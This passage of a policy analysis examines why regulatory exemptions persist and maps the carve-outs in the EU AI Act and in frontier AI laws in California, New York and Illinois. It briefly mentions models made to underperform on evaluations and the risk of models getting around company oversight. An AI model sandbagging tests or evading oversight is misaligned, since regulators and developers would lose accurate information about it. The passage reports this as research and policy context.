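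Exemptions seem to have been harder to end when firms had invested more in them. Ending the swaps exemption took a financial crisis, and the industry still kept several parts of it. The Japanese and Californian exemptions, on which firms had spent little, ended without a disaster, and less of them survived. Coate and Morris would predict this, but the three exemptions also differ in many other ways, including the political power of the firms involved. Banks would probably have been harder to regulate than Japanese shops even if the banks had invested nothing.

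Tools for complying existed, at least in part, in all three cases, so these cases can't show whether an exemption is harder to remove without such tools. Having the tools doesn't guarantee removal either. The UK made its pension fund exemption permanent in 2025, although clearing houses had been handling swaps for more than twenty years.

Because all three exemptions ended, they also can't show how often exemptions end, or whether crises, wider reforms and expiry dates usually lead to removal. Finding out would require following a large group of exemptions from their creation, including those that nobody ever challenged. Some exemptions likely to be in that group have survived a crisis or an expiry date. Coal ash is still exempt from the hazardous waste rules, despite the ash spill in Tennessee three months after AIG's rescue. The exemption for small companies' audits outlasted its expiry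 dates, and even California's exemptions lasted two years past their first end date.

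## Is compliance infrastructure the cause of entrenchment?

Compliance infrastructure is probably a minor cause of entrenchment in most cases. Software, templates and advisers have shaped how firms interpret a rule's scope, but when lawmakers tried to change that scope, opponents were usually protecting something else, such as a power plant or an annual saving. An exemption may instead persist because exempt firms have sunk investments that depend on it, because nobody is paying attention to it, because the firms are good at lobbying, or because it is the right policy.

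The five explanations differ in who should resist removal.

| Explanation | Who should resist removal | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk investment by exempt firms | Exempt firms, more strongly as they invest more | Firms fight just as hard before they have invested anything |
| Compliance infrastructure | Covered firms, vendors, advisers and officials who would have to redo their work | Vendors and advisers support removal |
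| Inattention | Nobody in particular | The exemption survives a serious review |
| Ordinary lobbying strength | Exempt firms, as strongly at the start as later | Equally influential firms get no exemption |
| The exemption is right | Anyone who studies it, including people with no stake | Lawmakers who start without the exemption don't create it |

Only the first two clearly count as entrenchment, since lobbying strength and good reasons for an exemption don't depend on already having one. Inattention is a borderline case, because an exemption nobody thinks about may be easy to end once someone notices it.

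| Case | Explanation that fits best | What compliance infrastructure did |
|---|---|---|
| Old US power plants | Sunk investment | Little |
| Chemicals already in use | Sunk investment | Purchasing checks didn't stop the 2016 reform |
| Cars that count as trucks | Sunk investment | Little |
| Drilling waste | Inattention, or the merits | No sign of an effect |
| Coal ash | The merits, because of its volume | Little, though recyclers relied on its legal label |
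| Small companies' audits | Lobbying strength | Audit firms opposed the exemption |
| UK pension funds | The merits | The lack of clearing services became a reason to keep it |
| Australian small businesses | Lobbying strength | Possibly some, since few tools exist for exempt firms |
| Financial firms in state privacy laws | Lobbying strength, and the merits for banks | Copying spread the clause |
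| Swaps | Sunk investment and lobbying strength | Standard contracts protected the exemption, then made it easier to end |
| Small databases in Japan | None clearly, since little was at stake | Official guidelines helped to end it |
| Employee data in California | Lobbying strength | Existing systems helped employers only partly when it ended |
| Online advertising consent | Compliance infrastructure | Created the exemption |

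Compliance infrastructure is the best explanation in only one of the thirteen cases, and in that case no lawmaker had granted the exemption. These classifications are judgments, and some cases could fit two or three explanations. Investment and lobbying are especially hard to separate, because a firm with a lot to lose will spend more on lobbyists.

Regulators and legislators have also lifted audit and record-keeping duties from companies that had already paid to comply, which counts against the infrastructure account.

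### What close referendums show

Case studies can't show what would have happened if lawmakers had never created an exemption. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff found a way around a similar problem for policies in general. The abstract of his Stanford paper, which appears in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Persistence in policy* (2023), describes a dataset of more than 800 state policies voted on in close US referendums since 1900. He counted a vote as close if it ended within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50 percent.

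His method, a regression discontinuity design, relies on the role of luck in close votes. A measure that won 50.4 percent of the vote probably had about as much public support as one that won 49.6 percent, and about as good a case for it. Rain on election day might have reversed either result. Only the first became law, so if narrow winners are more often in force decades later than narrow losers, passing the vote is the likely reason.

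Freitas-Groff found that passing a referendum made the policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 and 100 years later. After a century, just under 80 percent of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force. Just under 40 percent of those that had narrowly failed were also in force, because many had passed at a later attempt. The 100-year figures depend on the oldest votes, from the first quarter of the twentieth century.

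These figures suggest that about half of the winners still in force after a century would be in force today even if they had lost. The other half seem to be in force only because they won by a few votes a hundred years ago.

Freitas-Groff's explanation is that people lose interest. *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a profile from Stanford's social science institute, IRiSS, describes his model as one of "time-varying political interest". A question tends to reach the ballot when attention to it is unusually high, and attention then falls back to normal. Opponents of a measure that passed don't organize to repeal it, and supporters of one that failed eventually stop trying. Many measures that narrowly fail do pass in the first few years or decades, but after that the gap between them and the measures that narrowly passed hardly closes.

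He found less persistence for measures that directly affected more people or had received more news coverage before the election campaign. People are likely to stay interested in those issues. Policies with large effects lasted no longer than trivial ones, whether he rated their importance himself or used official forecasts of their budget effects. He also found no sign that voters changed their minds in response to a policy, or that policies built their own support over time.

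This evidence counts against compliance infrastructure as a general cause of entrenchment. Software, contracts and advisers accumulate, so a policy should gain defenders as it ages. They should also accumulate most around policies that affect many people, but those policies were less persistent. Infrastructure also can't easily explain why a measure that narrowly failed stays off the books, because none builds up around a rule that doesn't exist. Loss of interest explains both why passed measures stay and why failed ones don't return.

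Many political scientists would be surprised that policies don't, on average, create support. *Policy Feedback* (Béland, Campbell and Weaver 2022) describes three decades of growing research on how existing policies reshape politics. Both findings can hold if a few policies create strong defenders and most create none, since those few would barely change an average over 800 policies.

The US government's treatment of cannabis may be one of those few. Under President Obama, the Justice Department took a lenient approach to businesses that followed state cannabis laws, in effect exempting them by interpretation. Jeff Sessions, an attorney general who opposed legalization, withdrew the policy in January 2018, but two years later enforcement against those businesses still hadn't visibly resumed. *Persistent unilateral action* attributes this to the policy itself, which had changed which groups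 had power. According to the paper, such policies usually don't last because presidents tend to act alone on behalf of groups too weak to get a law through Congress, and the same weakness makes it easy for the next president to reverse the action.

### From referendums to exemptions

Voters hear about referendums, but most exemptions are clauses in long bills that few people outside the industry read. Public interest in an exemption therefore starts low and can't fall much, while the exempt firms stay interested because their money depends on the exemption. Inattention and lobbying combine to produce a result like the one in Coate and Morris's model, in which only the firm lobbies.

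State constitutions often protect laws that voters have approved, as California's does, so part of the persistence Freitas-Groff measured could come from those legal barriers. But he found similar patterns, in smaller samples, for state legislation, acts of Congress and referendums in other countries. In his simulations, the effect of passing after 100 years was about a quarter smaller for measures with more than 55 percent support, because such measures are more likely to pass eventually anyway.

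Persistence was weaker where politicians could bargain over the amount. When a tax proposal or a bill in Congress failed, a milder version often passed later, so the original defeat may have little long-run effect on whether some version becomes law. A size threshold is like a tax rate because lawmakers can settle on any number. Congress and the SEC have changed which companies the audit requirement covers several times, always to exempt more of them.

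Apart from any difference in the cost of updating software, numbers may be easier to change than definitions because politicians can settle on a value between two numbers but not between two definitions. Evidence that lawmakers change thresholds more often than definitions therefore wouldn't by itself support the infrastructure account.

Freitas-Groff's data are also limited for this purpose because they include few observations in any single field, such as pollution control. He also counted a policy as in force if some version of it survived, so a law could count as in force even if legislators had rewritten its exemptions.

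*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill and Lang, 2023) applies the same method only to local votes on land conservation, and also suggests that a narrow defeat can last. Towns that narrowly rejected a measure later held, on average, about 0.5 more referendums than towns that narrowly approved one, and passed about 0.28 more. Later votes therefore made up for only a little more than a quarter of the narrow defeats.

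### The exemptions that nobody remembers

Scholars mostly write about exemptions that lasted. Suppose a legislature creates 1,000 exemptions and 800 of them lapse within ten years. Scholars write about 50 exemptions, and 45 of those are among the 200 survivors, because a law that expired on time gives them less to write about. A reader of their articles would conclude that nine in ten exemptions last, when only one in five do. The thirteen cases in the table have the same bias. Economists study the exemption for old power plants, for example, partly because it lasted for decades.

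Counts of every temporary provision in some group would avoid the bias, but few exist and they disagree.

Temporary US tax breaks are the best evidence for the pessimists. Fifty-two provisions expired at the end of 2014, and Congress revived all of them a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions that Expired in 2014 (“Tax Extenders”)* (2016). The Tax Policy Center's *What are tax extenders* notes that Congress renewed the research credit 16 times after 1981 before making it permanent in 2015. Lobbyists earn fees from each renewal, according to the Center's *The Perpetual, Immortal, Eternal, Never-Ending Tax Extenders*, so some of the advisers who work on a temporary exemption may prefer it to stay temporary.

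But even the 52 provisions are a selected sample. Many had already survived earlier rounds of renewal, and any tax break that Congress had permanently let expire before 2014 was no longer on the list.

*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) summarizes a study of temporary laws passed by Israel's parliament. Temporary laws rose from 3.5 percent of all legislation in the first parliament to 15.4 percent in the nineteenth. Most of those in the study expired, contrary to the common belief that such laws rarely do. That belief comes partly from the American sunset laws of the late 1970s, most of which legislators "simply rubber-stamped for extension", according to *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*.

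Australian federal regulations expire after about ten years unless the government remakes or exempts them (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, *Sunsetting of legislative instruments*, 2025). A 2017 official review counted 2,024 regulations and similar instruments that the government had listed as due to expire. The government had let 413 of them (about a fifth) lapse, repealed 340 and replaced 462. The other 809 had not lapsed or been repealed or replaced.

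The Australian list leaves out some of the most important regulations. In *Is ‘Sunsetting’ Limping Off into the Sunset?*, the lawyer Stephen Argument criticizes the government's 2016 decision to exempt the 22-year-old Migration Regulations from expiry. In 2017 the government exempted 17 more sets of regulations, including those on companies. The immigration minister said that remaking the Migration Regulations would be expensive and would create uncertainty for millions of visa holders and for industries that depend on migrants. The government warned of "significant commercial uncertainty" if the companies regulations expired.

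These officials argued that a rule should stay because many people had organized their affairs around it, as Pierson's theory would predict. Argument questions the claim about expense. The minister had also said that officials kept the Migration Regulations up to date, and if so, remaking them shouldn't have cost much.

The EU's directive on hazardous substances in electronics limits materials such as lead and mercury, with temporary exemptions where manufacturers have no workable substitute. The European Commission's *Exemptions Procedure* explains that an exemption expires unless someone applies in time to renew it, in which case it can outlast its expiry date while the Commission reviews the request. A firm that wants a new exemption has to comply while it waits.

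According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2023), decisions on exemption requests take more than two years on average, and more than 60 requests were pending in December 2022. Slow decisions therefore favor firms that already have an exemption over firms that want one. The Commission also reports that competitors and campaign groups take part in reviews less often, which can leave it with evidence from only one side. Outsiders probably lose interest because many of the remaining exemptions matter to only a few companies.

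Amarir and Osterman's *Status of Lead Exemptions in the European Union's Directive* lists requests for lead exemptions and the advice that outside consultants gave on them. Of the 37 requests listed for 2012 to mid-2015, the consultants recommended granting 26 and rejected two, both for decorative lamps. Applicants withdrew five, and the consultants suspended work on the other four. These counts leave out exemptions that lapsed because nobody made a request, but the paper also lists expired exemptions, so a researcher could use its tables to calculate how often lead exemptions lapse.

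Even a reliable lapse rate wouldn't measure entrenchment, because a law may expire after doing its job, and a legislature may renew an exemption because the reason for it still holds. To measure entrenchment, researchers would need to take only the exemptions whose original reason had gone and count how many survived.

### What data would isolate the effect of infrastructure

Researchers would first need a complete list of exemptions, tracked from when lawmakers created them and including those that soon disappeared. Coglianese and colleagues' computer search for words that lift obligations could produce a first draft. For each exemption, researchers would record the original reason, what happens to it if nobody acts, how much exempt firms invested and spent on lobbying, and how many products, standard contracts and guides used its boundary.

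Important laws attract vendors, lobbyists and public attention together, so comparing exemptions with many vendors to those with few wouldn't show whether the vendors cause entrenchment. Researchers would need cases where the amount of infrastructure differed for some unrelated reason. American state privacy laws come close, since several states copied the same exemption for financial companies. If infrastructure causes entrenchment, states whose laws vendors happened to support earlier should have been slower to narrow the exemption. But vendors probably start with large states, which may also have stronger business lobbies.

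A regulator could run a cleaner experiment by publishing free compliance templates for exempt firms and choosing by lottery which industries get them first. Researchers could then ask firms in every industry what it would cost them to comply. If the firms with templates gave much lower estimates, that would support the claim that exempt firms look expensive to cover because nobody has built tools for them.

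The easiest evidence to collect may already exist in the responses to public consultations, like the one the UK Treasury held on pension funds. Researchers could record who wrote each response and which costs it mentioned. If a software company or a covered firm opposed a wider scope because it would have to rebuild its systems, that would be direct evidence for the infrastructure account. If an exempt firm mentioned its factories, that would be evidence for sunk investment. However, people give officials the reasons they expect to work, which may not be their real ones.

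A convincing study would also need far more cases than anyone has collected. Suppose infrastructure lowers the share of exemptions that lawmakers remove within twenty years from 50 percent to 30 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 90 exemptions with a lot of infrastructure and 90 with little.

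## Which carve-outs do frontier AI rules contain, and what is being built around them?

Frontier AI laws are new enough that researchers could follow their exemptions from the start. EU duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's law starts in January 2027, and Illinois won't require audits until 2028. Lawyers, standards bodies and software companies are already building products around these laws.

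### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and the general-purpose models on which many systems run. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and medical devices, and to models that pose "systemic risk". Its scope clause covers providers that put systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

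The Act excludes AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the reason for this exclusion is unlikely to fade. The Act also excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, along with most testing before a product goes on sale. A model that a company uses only for internal processes can also fall outside the Act. Under one of the recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, such a model generally doesn't count as being on the market unless those processes are essential to a product or affect people's rights.

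Open-source models without systemic risk get partial relief. A provider qualifies by publishing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its architecture and information on its use under a free license. It then doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, though it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

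The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Providers of models above the threshold must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

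Some of the boundary comes from the Commission's interpretation. Its July 2025 guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. If the original took 3×10²⁵ FLOP, a company could use up to 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it without exceeding that threshold.

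The Act also gives providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 until August 2, 2027 to make those models comply. This deferral has a fixed end, like the one for owners of old underground fuel tanks. Developers replace their main models so quickly that few of the older ones may matter by then.

### High-risk systems and the July 2026 amendment

High-risk systems already on sale when the duties for them begin have no such deadline. They stay exempt until the provider significantly changes their design, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Old American power plants were exempt on similar terms, which gave their owners a reason to avoid modifying them. Software usually changes more often than boilers, so the AI exemption may end sooner.

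The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, enlarged the exempt group. It was published on July 24 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It delayed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

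Systems that companies launch during the extra months will be exempt too. Suppose a company sells the first copy of a résumé-screening program in November 2027. It can keep selling that program for years without certification if the design doesn't change, because the exemption depends on when the type and model was first sold, not when each copy is sold. A rival that launches an equivalent program in January 2028 has to meet every requirement first.

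Legislators attributed the delay to unfinished technical standards and guidance and to national authorities that weren't ready, and argued that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. Missing infrastructure prolonged the exemption, much as a shortage of clearing services helped to prolong the one for UK pension funds. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so an unfinished standard won't by itself postpone the duties, although they had to move an earlier fixed date to do this.

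The amendment changed the Act's scope in other ways:

- It moved machinery out of most of the Act and told the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028.
- It narrowed the term "safety component", which helps to decide whether a system is high-risk, so that it depends on the purpose the provider intends.
- It gave the Commission power to limit some duties where another EU product law protects people equally well.
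- It banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, from December 2, 2026.

The ban shows that legislators can still add to the Act, although most of the amendment's changes to its scope reduced or delayed duties.

### Three states with one definition

California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning, so further training can bring a model above the threshold.

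Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

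New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two numbers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Model threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same | The same |
| Threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million in revenue | The same | The same |
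| Public report on a model | Only when the developer releases it | The same | The same |
| Models used only inside the company | Summaries of risk assessments go to the state, normally every three months | The same | The same |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

The three laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer needn't publish a report on a model that only its own staff use. But a large developer's public framework must explain how it handles the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. In California and New York, the quarterly summaries are exempt from public records laws, which limits what the public can see more than what the state can see. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the exemption among the changes that legislators made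 to the California bill, which would originally have made the assessments public.

The gaps are larger when the carve-outs combine. A new laboratory might have billions of dollars in funding and no product, and use 3×10²⁶ operations to train a model for its own research. Its revenue would be too low for it to count as a large developer, so it would need no framework or quarterly summaries and, in Illinois, no audit. Because it had released nothing, it would need no public report either. California would still require it to report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

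New York's original law would have covered this laboratory more fully. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined large developers by their spending on computing, with thresholds of $5 million on a single frontier model and $100 million in total. It also covered models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) and required yearly independent audits. Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law, signed in March 2026, adopted California's revenue test and almost all of its wording on frontier models, and dropped the distillation and audit provisions.

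New York made that change by copying California's text, as other states had copied Virginia's privacy exemption for financial institutions. Lobbying may also have contributed, since the new version was easier on developers. Compliance software can't explain the change, because Hochul and the legislators reached their agreement before California's law took effect.

Illinois then kept California's scope and added an annual audit requirement. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as otherwise very similar in scope and substance. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), they amount to a de facto national standard. A practitioner quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* thinks the common approach could be the "bones of a consensus approach" that federal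 legislation later reflects. If so, federal law might have the same gaps.

The remaining differences in scope are small. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts Empire AI, a research consortium, and exempts accredited universities in the state when they do AI research. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* doesn't count giving outsiders access mainly for research as deployment. California and New York also exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, so a developer's framework needn't address lawful military use.

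### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so a developer that used a model only internally might never need approval. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could let them see unreleased models. It would defer most of its measures for 18 months.

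### What would end each carve-out

| Carve-out | Kind | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| EU: military and national security use | Activity | A new EU law |
| EU: scientific research | Activity | The provider puts the model or system on the market |
| EU: some open-source models | Category | The model poses systemic risk, or the provider restricts the license |
| EU: models at or below 10²⁵ FLOP | Size threshold | The Commission designates the model or lowers the number |
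| EU: small modifications of another provider's model | Interpretation | The Commission changes its guidelines, or a court disagrees with them |
| EU: general-purpose models from before August 2025 | Deferral | August 2, 2027 |
| EU: high-risk duties | Deferral | December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 |
| EU: high-risk systems already on sale | Date | A significant design change, or August 2, 2030 for public authorities' systems |
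| States: models at or below 10²⁶ operations | Size threshold | A new state law |
| States: developers with revenue of $500 million or less | Size threshold | The developer grows, or a new state law |
| States: no public report on internal models | Activity | The developer releases the model |
| New York: universities and Empire AI | Category | A new state law |
| Illinois: framework and audits | Deferral | January 1, 2028 |

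New York's regulator can consider further reporting and publication requirements, so it may be able to narrow the gap for internal models without new legislation.

The compute thresholds are fixed, but the amount of computing used in training changes quickly. As developers train larger models, more models will cross 10²⁶ operations. At the same time, better training methods let developers match an older model with less computing. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 8×10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ in three years, and a developer could then train an equally capable model without coming under any of the three state laws.

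California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may later pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be needed. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider how easily outsiders can check whether a company is covered, how simple the definitions are, and how well they match federal and international ones. These criteria are sensible, but they favor simple numerical thresholds that other governments already use. The department can only recommend changes, so the definitions will stay as they are unless the legislature acts.

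### Tools that build in a law's boundary

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models, drafted by outside experts. Its safety chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Its transparency chapter includes a form for documenting facts such as how much computing went into training. Providers of open-source models that qualify for the Act's relief don't have to follow the transparency chapter, so a company that uses the code as its checklist also adopts the Act's exemptions.

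The code is voluntary, and the July 2026 amendment notes that it has limited legal effect. Providers can rely on it to show they comply, but following it doesn't create a legal presumption that they do. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity through a binding act. A voluntary code should be easier to revise than a law, although companies might still resist changes to a form their staff already know how to fill in.

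Technical standards could make the boundary harder to change. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk systems. A provider that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The amendment tells the Commission to request further standards based on these for products that fall under both the AI Act and other product laws. Changing the duties on high-risk systems could then mean revising several sets of standards.

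The amendment also requires certification bodies to apply under codes that match the Act's categories. Eleven codes cover AI in regulated products, and three cover biometric systems, such as facial recognition. A body can't use the Act's procedure to certify a system that the Act doesn't class as high-risk. If legislators added a new category that needed outside certification, they would also need to add a code, and certifiers would have to qualify for it.

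Illinois's audits will also be limited to what the law covers. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audit duty a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that an independent auditor will check whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls and identify material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state. The audit should cover internal use because the law's duties do, but an auditor checking compliance with SB 315 has no reason to examine a company below the revenue threshold.

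Audit firms would probably support lowering that threshold, as they opposed the exemption for small companies under Sarbanes-Oxley. Very few developers meet it now. An auditor with only two or three possible clients may hesitate to criticize one of them, which could weaken the audits even though the law bars certain conflicts of interest.

### Tools that reach past the boundary

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, has no compute or revenue threshold. Any organization that develops or uses AI can pay a certifier to check that it has suitable policies, assigns responsibility and assesses risks. The organization, rather than the law, determines which of its activities the certificate covers. Similarly, the assessor of Google's privacy program relied on Google's own description of it. The standard dates from December 2023, before legislators adopted the AI Act, and certification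 doesn't give an organization the Act's presumption of compliance.

Software companies also market to firms that the laws don't cover. Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026) addresses firms that use AI but don't train it and so might think the law doesn't concern them. Airia predicts that the duties will "flow downstream through contracts and procurement". This is a sales pitch, and Airia benefits if a narrow law sounds broad, but contracts have already spread some GDPR duties to suppliers that the law exempts. A vendor with customers both inside and outside a law's scope would also have little reason to defend the boundary.

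A separate bill, in a text the Illinois General Assembly published, would let a developer with a similar safety protocol satisfy a duty by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements adopted under the article on codes of practice in the EU's AI Act. Illinois would then depend on a document that the EU could change without consulting the state.

AI companies have also let outside evaluators work inside them, which none of the three state laws requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though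 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Evaluators with this kind of access could examine models before release, including some that never appear in a public report. What they can examine depends on their agreements with the companies. California requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but it doesn't require developers to give those third parties access.

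Voluntary practices like these can also influence later laws. California's legislators noted that the major developers had already adopted frontier AI frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 made them compulsory for large developers. The law also accepts a "system card", which many developers already publish with a new model, as the required report. Part of the compliance infrastructure therefore existed before the law, as in Edelman's account of how organizations supply the content of the rules that govern them. If legislators later require evaluators inside companies, they may start from the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated.

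### How firms might move outside the EU Act

Firms can also change their products or organization to fit an exemption, as carmakers did when they designed family vehicles to count as trucks. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists ways that firms might do this under the AI Act, including only behavior that would follow the letter of the law, defeat its purpose and save the firm money. It cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, while fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue. Firms therefore have reason both to reduce their duties and to avoid openly breaking the rules.

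Yew and colleagues sort the strategies by whether a firm tries to leave the Act's scope, claim an exemption or move into a category with lighter duties.

| Strategy | Aim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Have a person outside the EU turn the AI's output into a decision, so that arguably no AI output reaches the EU | Leave the scope | Hypothesis |
| Wrap an AI system in ordinary rule-based software | Leave the scope | Hypothesis |
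| Organize commercial work as research | Claim an exemption | Hypothesis, though research datasets have ended up in commercial products |
| Call a model open source while withholding important parts or restricting its use | Claim an exemption | Critics have documented the practice, but not as a response to the Act |
| Present a system for schools as a general-purpose model | Lighter category | May already be happening, since companies promote general-purpose models for education |
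| Choose flattering tests, or make a model underperform on them | Lighter category | Researchers made models underperform in experiments |
| Distill a small model from a large one to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP | Lighter category | Distillation works, but nobody has shown that a firm used it to avoid the threshold |
| Define a system's intended uses narrowly, so that a customer who goes beyond them takes on the provider's duties | Lighter category | Hypothesis, with similar disputes over responsibility under the GDPR |

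Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little avoidance of the Act had been documented when they wrote. This is weak evidence that firms won't try it, because the duties on high-risk systems still haven't started. Some avoidance strategies might also fail in court. Under one of the Act's recitals, the Act should cover output intended for use in the EU, to prevent circumvention, so a court might not accept that using a foreign employee takes a system outside the Act. Yew and colleagues also accept that some loopholes lead to useful innovation.

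It can be hard to tell avoidance from an ordinary business decision. A company in California could train a model with 5×10²⁶ operations, use it only internally, and sell a much smaller model trained from scratch on the large one's outputs. It wouldn't have to publish a report on either, because it hasn't released the large model and the small one is under the threshold. New York's original distillation clause would have covered the small one. But the company might have done the same without the law, because small models are cheaper to run.

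Yew and colleagues propose using technical standards to close some of the gaps, for example by specifying what an open-source release must include or how to count the computing used when developers spread training across many machines. If standards bodies adopted this proposal, compliance infrastructure would narrow an exemption.

### Compliance on paper

A company that stays within a law's scope might still do little more than produce the required documents. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that sells an AI system to a business. The vendor chooses how open to be to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm, and must meet a minimum standard of openness to make the sale. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system, and the authorities can punish the vendor only when there is evidence.

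In the model, the vendor meets only the minimum openness requirement, because more openness would cost money and make punishment more likely. The customer monitors to recover losses, but monitoring works less well if leaving the vendor is expensive. A locked-in customer therefore monitors less, and the vendor spends less on prevention because it expects less evidence against it. In Burnat and Davidson's example, the chance of harm without prevention is 60 percent.

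| Setting | Prevention by the vendor | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive to switch, no independent audit | 0.23 | 37 percent |
| Cheaper to switch, no independent audit | 0.33 | 27 percent |
| Cheaper to switch, strong independent audit | 0.60 | 0 |

A strong enough audit would eliminate the harm in this example even if switching remained expensive. That supports Illinois's decision to require audits, but only if auditors get real access. Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit can become a formality.

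"Lock-in" here means a customer's cost of changing vendors, not the survival of an exemption. The model takes the minimum standard as given, so it can't explain why lawmakers leave a boundary where it is. Setting the model's penalty to zero suggests that a vendor outside the law might do no prevention, in which case the model's chance of harm stays at 60 percent. Real vendors would probably do more, since the model leaves out the effect of reputation over time. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to fit data.

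### When entrenchment could first show

It is too early to observe entrenchment in any of these laws. The reasons for most of the exemptions still hold or remain in dispute, and many of the duties have not begun. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. New York gave up a wider scope before its law began to apply, which shows how fast one state's definition can spread but not that anyone had come to depend on that definition.

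Several decisions over the next two years could provide evidence:

- **California's definitions, from January 2027.** If the Department of Technology recommends a change and legislators refuse because it would break the match with New York and Illinois, the shared definition will have become an obstacle.
- **Older general-purpose models, August 2027.** Requests for more time would be more telling if they came from businesses that had built products on those models, because that would show that reliance had spread beyond the providers.
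- **High-risk duties, December 2027.** Another postponement because standards were late would again show the effect of missing infrastructure. A postponement because companies had designed products around the exemption would be evidence of sunk investment.
- **New York's first annual report and Illinois's first audits, 2028.** New York's regulator must include any changes to the law that it recommends. The audits will show what it costs to check a large developer, and so whether the same audit would be affordable for a smaller one.

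## Should duties on frontier AI come early or late?

Lawmakers who revise the first frontier AI rules over the next two years will face a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people usually know too little about its effects to justify changing it. Later the effects are clear, but "control has become costly and slow", according to a passage from the book that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

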